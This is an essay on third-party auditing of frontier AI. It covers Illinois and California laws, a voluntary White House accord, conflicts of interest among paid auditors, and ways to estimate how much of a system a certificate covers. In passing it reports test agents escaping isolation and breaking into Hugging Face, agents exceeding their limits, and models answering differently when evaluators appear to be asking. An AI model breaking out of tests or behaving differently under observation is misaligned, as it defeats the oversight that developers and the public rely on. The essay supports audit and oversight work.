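Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

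The law firm Cooley (2026) lists four tasks for the auditor: judging whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, assessing its internal controls and governance, identifying material deviations, and recommending improvements where appropriate. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit more narrowly, as a check of compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. The difference may be small in practice, because that section contains the main safety duties and requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

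According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the catastrophic risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. An Illinois auditor would therefore have good reason to ask how a developer isolates and monitors its tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, it would be odd for a developer to argue that a test isn't internal "use".

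The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that it covers only the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Flattery, biased hiring and wrongly refused refunds don't count. A breach that does little damage also falls below the threshold. But the definition concerns foreseeable risk, so a developer whose agents have already broken into one company would have to consider what they might do to a hospital or a bank.

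Within those limits, each developer sets its own thresholds. An auditor can find that a company followed its framework even if the framework would have allowed a dangerous test, much as a SOC 2 auditor can approve a weak control that the company chose. The Act reduces this problem by listing subjects that every framework must address, but it doesn't prescribe how strict a framework must be on them.

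The deadline for reporting incidents has a similar gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If a case like the Hugging Face attack qualified, OpenAI's 72 hours would have started on about 20 July, when it linked the attack to its agents, rather than on 11 July. Slow detection would not have broken the deadline, so the auditor would have to examine whether a company's monitoring is fast enough. Whether the case would qualify is also uncertain. One part of the definition covers models that deceive their developers "outside a controlled test", and lawyers could dispute whether a test is still controlled once the agents have left it.

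Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Even $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the audit duty covers. Companies may worry more about the published report. Cooley, which advises developers, warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege in the audit. This is normal legal advice, but a company that uses privilege too broadly could keep its most useful findings from the people who need them.

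OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. The bill's sponsor in the House, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses the number of auditors but not TechNet's fair objection that they would lack standards to measure against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) generally finds value in outside assessment, but it also describes reliable evaluations as notoriously difficult to construct. Still, an auditor can establish without a national standard that nobody was watching a test, or that a company ignored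 its own rules.

### California's auditor rules and the White House accord

California has started by regulating AI auditors rather than developers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws enacted there in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As described, neither law requires developers to have an audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license independent verification organisations. The coalition's account is a supporter's, since its own experts testified in favour of outside audits and advised on the bills.

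Registration could address part of TechNet's objection if the standards turn out to be specific. But a broad definition of "AI audit" might require academics and journalists to register before they test a product, and a narrow one would let an unregistered firm sell the same service by calling it an "assessment".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers at length:

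1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

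The first layer includes ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so the accord addresses the test breaches more directly than Illinois does, and it has no $1 billion threshold. The accord mentions training and deployment but not testing. A company that used this wording to exclude its tests from the audit would be ignoring the most obvious example of the problem.

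A control can be "operating as intended" and still be inadequate. If a company intends its monitoring software to produce one report a week, and it does, the control meets that requirement even if an agent can spend six days inside another organisation before anyone looks. An auditor therefore also needs permission to judge whether the intention is adequate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet and set standards themselves.

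| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law | Voluntary |
| Who has to have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody, under these two laws | Six signatories, by their own promise |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance, mainly on catastrophic risk | Left to the standards | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
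| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The laws regulate who may offer audits | The developer |
| Who receives the findings | The state, and the public in redacted form | Left to the standards | A committee of the company's board |

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the companies' move toward self-regulation with the White House as in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She also warns about assessment firms that accept a narrow scope or assess controls they helped to design. Desai runs Schellman,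 which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the gap she describes is visible in the text of the accord.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the developer picks its auditor. In Illinois, the developer also pays the auditor, although McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the payment can't depend on the result and that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer. These limits rule out a bonus for a good report, but they don't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again next year.

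Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst at one agency thought a security too risky for an AAA rating, the highest, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. Strict agencies lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ones came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Governments had certified the agencies, but certification alone didn't prevent the problem.

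A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client, about the price of an AAL-2 audit, and expects to keep the client for five years. If a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the client immediately, it costs the auditor an expected $1.5 million. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Even if a lax auditor were certain to be fined that much, a harsh report would still cost more. If regulators caught only one lax audit in ten, the fine would have to exceed $15 million. Conscience and reputation also count, and many auditors are honest even when it costs them money, but if a system depends on this, dishonest auditors will gradually take over the market.

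Scholl criticises a proposal for independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom defends the proposal, which resembles an earlier one by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers who took part would receive partial protection from certain kinds of legal liability.

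Supporters argue that this would separate technical facts from political decisions. The verifiers would compete to develop better measurements, and one that certified unsafe companies could lose its licence and with it its whole business. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the verifier could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client. Transparency Coalition similarly argues that auditors stake their reputation on every signature, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Scholl accepts the example but notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

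The comparison with credit ratings is more persuasive about incentives than about how long errors would stay hidden. A loan may take years to default, whereas a second auditor can repeat many AI tests within days and check whether the first reported the results honestly. Governments would have to pay for these repeat tests and publish the results. AI customers also have less reason than investors to demand accuracy. Investors who bought badly rated loans stood to lose their own money, but an AI company's customers lose little when its agents break into somebody else's network. Scholl adds that some buyers may even prefer a lax verifier, because the developer can then spend more on features. If certification also limits liability, the victim of a breach could have a weaker claim because an auditor it never chose had approved the developer of the AI that attacked it.

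### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding evaluators inside AI companies would give outsiders much more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September, and Anthropic has since engaged the consultancy Accenture to do it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training and talk to the staff who build it, which would be far better than a product test for finding an unsupervised experiment.

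It would also put the evaluators in daily contact with the people they judge. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, expects evaluators to become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. But he also says that auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents are no more use to them than none. The contact that auditors need could therefore make them less critical. Rotating the evaluators every year or so would reduce this problem, but what each team had learned would be lost. Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, and Edwards, who directs a consultancy, both have a professional interest in how companies arrange audits.

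Embedded evaluators may also get different answers from the models than ordinary customers do. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that an evaluator working through a company account should repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

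Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose of the audit. This seems too strict, since publishing details of an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. A better safeguard would be to give the unredacted report to a public authority, as Illinois requires, so that somebody outside the company can see what it removed.

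### Other ways to pay and choose

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says it wants state or pooled funding in the long run. It is also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model, because they find little evidence about which works best, but their AAL-3 requires funding from outside the audited company.

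| Who pays or chooses | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and chooses | Quick to start, and needs no new institution | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Insurers pay | They lose money if they underestimate a risk that they cover | They have little reason to look for harms outside the policy |
| Business customers pay | They rely on the system and want it to work | They may not care about harm to others |
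| A regulator or industry body pays from a levy | The auditor doesn't depend on one client | Large companies may influence how the body spends the money |
| A public body assigns auditors at random | Developers can't shop for a lenient one | Good auditors gain no extra work by being good |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they profit from estimating risk accurately. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which sells such insurance and has other roles in its own certification scheme, so the company has a commercial interest in this suggestion. As with AIUC's own policies, insurers would count only losses that someone claims, and the victim of a test breach can't claim if it doesn't know which company's model entered its systems.

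Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but Scholl points out that it also removes the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. A public body could keep some competition by having a second team repeat a sample of audits, then weighting the lottery toward auditors whose findings held up. This would reward accuracy instead of leniency, but with only a handful of companies above the Illinois threshold, it would take years to collect enough audits to compare auditors. For faster results, smaller developers would have to join the scheme, or the public body would have to score individual tests within each audit.

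Removing the payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators also need access to a company's future models, which gives even an unpaid non-profit a reason to soften its criticism. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and want companies to embed several evaluation organisations instead of one. They also say that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. The Forum's founding members are evaluation organisations that could do this work, but the conditions would bind them as well as their competitors.

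A large consultancy may find the condition about other business hard to meet. Accenture deploys technology for companies and governments, and any substantial projects that used Anthropic's models would give it a commercial reason to want those models to look safe. The letter's conditions would help outsiders judge such an arrangement only if the companies disclosed the value of all their contracts with each other, including those unrelated to evaluation.

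The letter also treats serious incidents as part of the evaluators' job, along with training, deployment and daily operations. To investigate a test breach, they would need the same access to the testing contractor and the host. Neither the developer's consent nor the source of the evaluators' pay can guarantee that access. A state could provide it by law, as aviation authorities do for crash investigators, who can question an airline's maintenance contractor without asking the airline.

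## Estimating how much of the control loop a certificate covers

An investigator who can question every contractor and host still has to say how much of the control loop the investigation reached, and there is no accepted measure of this. The AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit justifies, not how much of the loop it examined. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for statistical certificates, finds that no major regulatory framework even sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specifies how to verify that a system stays below it.

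Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a 2025 count by Rismani and others in which 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system. These percentages show where researchers have put their effort. A buyer can't use them to work out what a particular certificate covers, because a certifier might use three good tests of the whole system and ignore hundreds of tests of models.

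A certifier can still make rough estimates by counting links in a diagram, past incidents or days of operation. The estimates below are for the refund agent, and every number about the shop is invented.

### Drawing up the refund agent's control structure

An estimate of coverage needs a list of what there is to cover. The control structures of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can supply one. The full method has four steps:

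1. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a boundary around the system, and lists the hazards, which are conditions inside the boundary that could lead to a loss. Rismani and colleagues count any violation of something a stakeholder values as a loss. The shop's list should therefore include honest customers who never get their £40 as well as money paid to thieves.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, with an arrow for each command and each piece of feedback.
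3. For every command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes four ways from the method's handbook. A command can be missing when it is needed, cause harm when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon.
4. The analyst works out loss scenarios, the circumstances that would produce each unsafe command, and turns them into safety requirements.

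For example, the manager can lower the agent's payment limit. During a wave of fraud, the manager might leave the limit at £500, lower it a fortnight late, or raise it again before the fraud has stopped. The manager might also lower it when there is no fraud, which would make honest customers with expensive purchases wait for the clerk. A loss scenario for the late command is that the manager sees refund figures only once a month. The matching requirement is a daily alert.

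Some evidence supports the method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse a train door control, an anti-lock brake and a collision avoidance system. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA than with two older techniques, but STPA took inexperienced analysts longer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is Google's own judgement, and important defects are easier to recognise after the incidents have happened.

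The analyst's choice of boundary affects every later figure. Rismani and colleagues draw it around the parts that designers, developers or operators can control to some degree. A strict reading would exclude the forum where customers exchange successful phrases, so the example uses a wider boundary. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, so the agent has two positions in the diagram.

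Suppose two analysts, A and B, draw the diagram separately. The table lists every link they found, meaning every arrow that carries a command or information. They then agree on a severity from 1 to 5 for the harm each link could cause if it went wrong. The certifier tested the agent together with its tools and the clerk's approval step.

| Link | Found by | Severity | Examined |
|---|---|---|---|
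| Scaffold gives the agent the refund policy | A and B | 3 | Yes |
| Agent orders a refund | A and B | 3 | Yes |
| Payment tool blocks refunds above the limit | A and B | 3 | Yes |
| Payment tool reports the result to the agent | A and B | 1 | Yes |
| Customer sends a message and photograph | A and B | 2 | Yes |
| Agent replies to the customer | A and B | 1 | Yes |
| Agent passes large refunds to the clerk | A and B | 2 | Yes |
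| Clerk approves or refuses | A and B | 3 | Yes |
| Memory supplies earlier conversations | A | 2 | Yes |
| Filter removes suspicious photographs | A | 2 | Yes |
| Agent's logs go to the developer | A | 1 | Yes |
| Order database confirms the delivery | B | 1 | Yes |
| Manager rewrites the instructions | A and B | 5 | No |
| Monthly figures reach the manager | A and B | 4 | No |
| Developer installs a new model | A and B | 5 | No |
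| Developer updates the scaffold | A and B | 4 | No |
| Supplier replaces a software component | A | 5 | No |
| Customers copy successful phrases | A | 4 | No |
| Manager changes the payment limit | A | 4 | No |
| Developer earns a fee per closed request | B | 3 | No |
| Owner sets the manager a target for refund costs | B | 2 | No |

### Counting the links, including those nobody found

Analyst A listed 18 links and analyst B listed 15. They had 12 in common, so together they found 21. The certifier examined 12 of the 21, or 57 per cent.

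Both analysts may have missed something. Biologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Here, A had already found 12 of B's 15 links, or 80 per cent. If B's list is a fair sample of all the links, A found about 80 per cent of everything there is, and 18 is 80 per cent of 22.5. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

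estimated total = 18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

On this estimate, one or two links are still missing from the diagram, and the certificate covers 12 of 22.5, or 53 per cent.

The formula assumes that one analyst's chance of finding a link doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Two software engineers who trained together tend to notice the same links and overlook the same ones. Their lists overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated coverage too high. If the shop really had 30 links, including nine that neither engineer would think to look for, they would still calculate 22.5 and report 53 per cent coverage when the true figure was 40 per cent.

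Analysts with very different backgrounds cause the opposite error, an underestimate of coverage. If an engineer and a shop assistant listed 18 and 15 links but shared only six, the estimated total would be 45 and the coverage 27 per cent. This error is safer for a buyer, and the pair would also have found 27 real links instead of 21. Lists this short give imprecise results in either case. One fewer shared link would lower the 53 per cent to 49, so the certifier should report "about half".

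A more basic difficulty is that links have no natural unit. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a more detailed version, which modelled more control actions and found more hazards but took longer. If the refund analysts split the clerk's approval into five small steps and all five counted as examined, the certificate would cover 16 of 25 links, or 64 per cent, even though the certifier had done no more work.

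### Weighting the links by severity

Counting links gives the agent's polite reply to a customer the same weight as a new model. Weighting them by severity corrects for this. The 21 links total 60 points, and the 12 examined links account for 24 of them, so coverage falls to 40 per cent. The examined links average 2 points each and the others average 4. A certifier who tests whatever is easiest to test could well produce this pattern, since the agent stays fixed during a test, unlike the manager.

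The scores are opinions, however. If the analysts had given each of the nine unexamined links one point less, coverage would have been 47 per cent. Coverage also depends on what a point means. If each extra point meant twice as much harm, a link with 5 points would be 16 times as serious as a link with 1, and coverage would be 25 per cent. Expressing severity in pounds or injuries would make this choice explicit, but analysts would then have to guess the harm from events that have never happened.

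### Counting past incidents

Incident records don't depend on a complete diagram of the control loop. Suppose the shop has logged 40 incidents, from duplicate refunds to a customer falsely accused of fraud. In 22 of them, at least one cause lay in something the certificate covered, and in ten of those, every known cause did. The certificate therefore covers 55 per cent of incidents if one covered cause is enough, or 25 per cent if every known cause must be covered.

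These results differ so much because incidents usually have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into system factors, such as training, instructions and the scaffold; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent receives; and cognitive errors, where the agent misreads, misunderstands or decides badly. Suppose a thief uses an old receipt to get £300 from an agent. The receipt is a contextual factor. The agent never saw the date because a scaffold update had started to shorten receipts, which is a system factor, and its failure to ask for the date is a cognitive error. The certifier had tested old receipts but not scaffold updates, so this incident counts toward the 55 per cent but not the 25 per cent.

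A perfect examination could have prevented up to 55 per cent of the incidents if removing any one cause would have been enough to prevent each of them. The share falls toward 25 per cent if the remaining causes could have done the damage by themselves. An investigator can settle this for a single case by replaying it with one cause removed, but only with the right records. Ezell and colleagues note that incident databases rely largely on public information and seldom contain an agent's logs or written reasoning. Without these records, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent overlooked the date or never received it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and give investigators access on request.

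Definitions of an incident also vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that some include events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The paper found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI like those in established high-risk industries. It also leaves open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a fault in the payment tool, which the certifier examined, sends 200 customers their refund twice, counting each duplicate payment separately would add 199 incidents to the shop's log and raise coverage from 55 to 92 per cent, even though the certifier had missed the fault.

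A log also contains only what somebody noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. An honest customer who gives up on a £40 refund may report nothing. Such harm comes mostly from parts outside the certificate, such as the developer's fee or the owner's cost target, so the log probably overstates coverage.

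A successful certificate has the reverse effect on later logs. Suppose the certifier's findings lead the developer to fix every cause of the ten incidents whose causes were all in scope. If the next year is otherwise the same, the log will have 30 incidents, 12 of them with some cause in scope, and coverage will seem to have fallen from 55 to 40 per cent. The estimate is fairer if it uses incidents from before the first examination.

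### Counting days, and why the figures don't combine

The configuration that the certifier examined ran from 1 January until the developer changed the model on 1 April, which is 90 of 365 days, or 25 per cent of the year. The share of requests it handled is more useful to a buyer than the share of days. If refund requests peak after Christmas, those 90 days might contain 40 per cent of the year's requests.

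| Estimate | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Links found | 57% | How much of the known diagram did the certifier examine? |
| Links estimated to exist | 53% | How much is that if both analysts missed some? |
| Severity points | 40% | How much of the potential harm runs through the examined links? |
| Incidents with any cause in scope | 55% | In how many past cases could the examination have found something wrong? |
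| Incidents with all causes in scope | 25% | How many past cases could it have explained completely? |
| Days in use | 25% | For how much of the year did the certificate describe the running system? |

Multiplying these percentages together would not give a meaningful score. The product of 53, 40, 25 and 25 per cent is 1.3 per cent, but the first two measure the same links in different ways. The other two are shares of incidents and days, and they count some of the same gaps again. For example, the new model in April ended the 90 days, belongs to an unexamined link, and may have caused several of the incidents.

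Shares can be multiplied when each is a share of the one before. If the examined configuration handled 40 per cent of the year's requests, and 90 per cent of those were of a kind the certifier had tested, then 36 per cent of all requests met both conditions.

### How untested use dominates the result

A buyer may care less about coverage than about how often the agent will fail. Suppose the certifier shows that the agent fails on at most a share δ of requests under the tested conditions, and that a share *q* of real requests lies outside those conditions. The tests say nothing about the second group, so a guarantee has to allow for the possibility that the agent fails on all of them:

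overall failure rate ≤ (1 − *q*)δ + *q*

| Failure limit in tested conditions (δ) | Share of use outside them (*q*) | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |

Making the agent ten times as reliable in tested conditions improves the bound by less than one percentage point. Proving that improvement also takes many more tests. A certifier needs about 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1 per cent. Extending the tests to half of the uncovered requests would reduce the bound much more, to 6.0 per cent. If 75 per cent of the year's requests arrive after an untested change of model, the bound for the year is above 75 per cent, regardless of the earlier test results.

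This is a worst case, not a prediction. If the agent fails on 5 per cent of the untested requests, its overall failure rate is at most 1.4 per cent. Even a rough test of these requests is useful, because showing that the agent fails on no more than 20 per cent of them would lower the bound from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent.

The formula is a simple case of one that Levy and Perl use for a car's automatic emergency brake. They multiply the failure rate in each condition, such as glare or a scratched lens, by how often the car meets that condition, and add up the results. The total must stay below a limit that a public authority sets in advance. Their example uses a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion operating hours. If one hour in a million fell outside the listed conditions, the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate would already be about a thousand times that limit.

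Levy and Perl say that their certificate doesn't apply outside its stated range. They want software to detect when a system has left the range and switch it to a safe fallback. The refund agent's fallback could be the clerk. If the software sent nine out of ten unfamiliar requests to the clerk, *q* would fall from 10 to 1 per cent and the bound to about 2 per cent, plus any errors the clerk made.

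Their statistical method suits a refund agent less well than a brake. It assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution. When researchers tested it on language models by adding random typos to the text, the scores often failed the normality check, which removes the formal guarantee. Even so, in one comparison the estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. The method also covers only accidental variation. A thief searches for the one request in a thousand that works and then repeats it, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests offers little protection. The brake is a worked example, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that a full validation would need a real deployed system.

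### Gaps in companies' published frameworks

No one appears to have published a coverage percentage for a real AI certificate, but researchers have tried parts of the exercise. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) maps the control structure of a typical leading AI company that uses its own coding agents, based on published safety frameworks, reports on individual models, and laws. The structure had 21 rows, and the researchers found about 50 places where the public record was incomplete or inconsistent.

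Four control actions had no named executor:

- setting the policy on who may access what
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system
- reporting incidents

The documents described technical barriers such as access controls and isolated test environments in detail but did not identify who writes the rules these barriers enforce. Reviewers check each code change separately, so a series of harmless changes could gradually weaken the company's security without anyone checking their combined effect. The documents also named no one who could shrink a deployment, though they did name someone who could expand it.

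Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have filled these positions without disclosing it, so the gaps they counted are questions for an auditor to ask. Dividing the 50 gaps by the 21 rows would not give a coverage figure, because one row can have several gaps and a company that published less might have fewer statements to criticize. They also decided not to calculate probabilities, because catastrophic loss of control has never happened, which leaves no past rate to use, and there is no agreed way to break it down into steps that analysts could measure separately.

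### Audits of whole systems are mostly proposals

Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 65.5 per cent proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one, and about a third concerned healthcare. Certifiers therefore had few tested methods to choose from in November 2024, when the search took place.

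The review compares this work with aviation, where such audits are mandatory. Aviation requires independent auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence at the same level as the fault. Under the evidence requirement, a link in the refund agent's diagram would count as examined only if the certifier had tested both ends together. If the certifier had tested only five of the 12 links this way and used a simulated partner for the rest, coverage would drop from 53 to 22 per cent. Such rules don't prevent every accident. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after an inadequately reviewed update to the control software.

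### What incident reports leave out

Incident-based estimates also need better reports than developers write now. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) checks 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations in which AI agents exceeded their limits or could have. It separates the chance that an agent tries something forbidden from the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. If the agent tries in 10 per cent of cases and the barriers fail to stop 20 per cent of attempts, a forbidden action succeeds in 2 per cent of cases. A certifier can lower that figure by examining the agent or the barriers, but needs both numbers to know which needs more work.

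In 20 of the 22 incidents, the surroundings allowed the forbidden action to take effect, often because a supposedly isolated test had an open internet connection. But the reports describe the attempts that succeeded and omit how many others the barriers blocked. Nine reports leave unclear whether the agent could have completed its task by permitted means, and five omit whether it tried to stop. Only 11 of the 102 evaluations scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones, and none reported everything Bouke's calculation requires. Bouke did the first reading alone, but a second, blind reading covered all the incidents and a sample of the evaluations.

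When a developer publishes enough detail, the causes become much clearer. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack says that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks on the agents' message board came from those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. The choice of tasks was therefore probably part of the cause, and it belongs in the control structure too.

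### Rating the whole by its weakest stage

Some certifiers will want a single grade despite these difficulties. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage of a system's life, from the original idea to monitoring, one of four ratings. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, and the other three range from failing basic expectations to following best practice. The overall rating is that of the weakest stage.

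If the refund agent had five stages rated 4 and one rated 1, the average would be 3.5. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the overall rating would be 1, so the developer couldn't compensate for secret monitoring records with excellent documentation elsewhere. Refusing access also results in the worst rating instead of a narrower scope statement, which gives companies a good reason to grant access.

The rule is also crude because it gives a system with one bad stage the same overall rating as a system with six, so a developer who repairs five of the six gets no better rating. Kim and colleagues also weight the items within each stage equally, so poor record-keeping can lower the overall rating as much as having no plan for switching off a harmful system. A certifier could avoid much of this by publishing every stage's rating next to the overall one, as their report format does.

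They tried the framework on a tool for labelling business documents, which its owner had already abandoned, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed staff but did not collect the systems' data or performance results, so the trials could not test the framework's rating of outcomes. The framework did uncover real problems, including that the labelling tool existed partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI.

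### Disagreement between analysts

The results of all these methods depend on who applies them. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts with the same documents to produce different control structures and hazards. They regard this as normal, because such methods are meant to make judgements open to inspection. That is reasonable for finding hazards, where an extra item on the list does little harm, but it is more of a problem for a percentage, because the certifier divides by the number of items on the analyst's list.

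Fixed procedures may help. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which covers software that adjusts itself while running, gives analysts set steps for drawing the diagram and a minimum list of things to check. Its own analysts found that the steps helped them organise their thinking and prompted them to confirm details in the sources. They did not test whether people analysing the same system independently would reach the same results, which a certifier would need to know before comparing two products.

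Automating the analysis doesn't remove the disagreement. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compares STPA done by language models from five vendors on three hardware systems, and thoroughness differed more than threefold between vendors. If one model listed 20 links for the refund agent and another listed 60, the same 12 examined links would be 60 per cent of the first list and 20 per cent of the second. The overlap formula might not reveal the problem, because models trained on similar text may miss similar links.

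A third analyst can check the estimate with little effort. The two original lists imply that only one or two links are missing. If someone from the shop's customer service desk finds five more in an afternoon, the estimate was too low, and the certifier learns what kind of link the first two analysts overlooked.

### How a developer could raise its score

A developer with a financial interest in a high percentage can get one without making the agent safer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* shows how easily a perfect score can arise, even without bad intentions. When the software analysed its own method, it listed 156 potentially unsafe control actions and linked every one to a hazard, a safety requirement and a way of checking it. The paper explains that this follows from the design, because the software creates one entry for each combination of controller, action and type of error, then writes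 a requirement for each entry. The resulting table has no blanks, but the list may still omit parts of the real system.

The refund agent's developer could split examined links into small steps, argue for low severity scores on unexamined ones, or describe untested requests as misuse so they don't count toward *q*. It could also improve the share of days by postponing updates, including security repairs, which would make the agent more dangerous. When recording incidents, it could log near misses caused by the tested parts and overlook the rest. One key concern Kim and colleagues raise about their own framework is performative compliance, where a company goes through an assessment for show.

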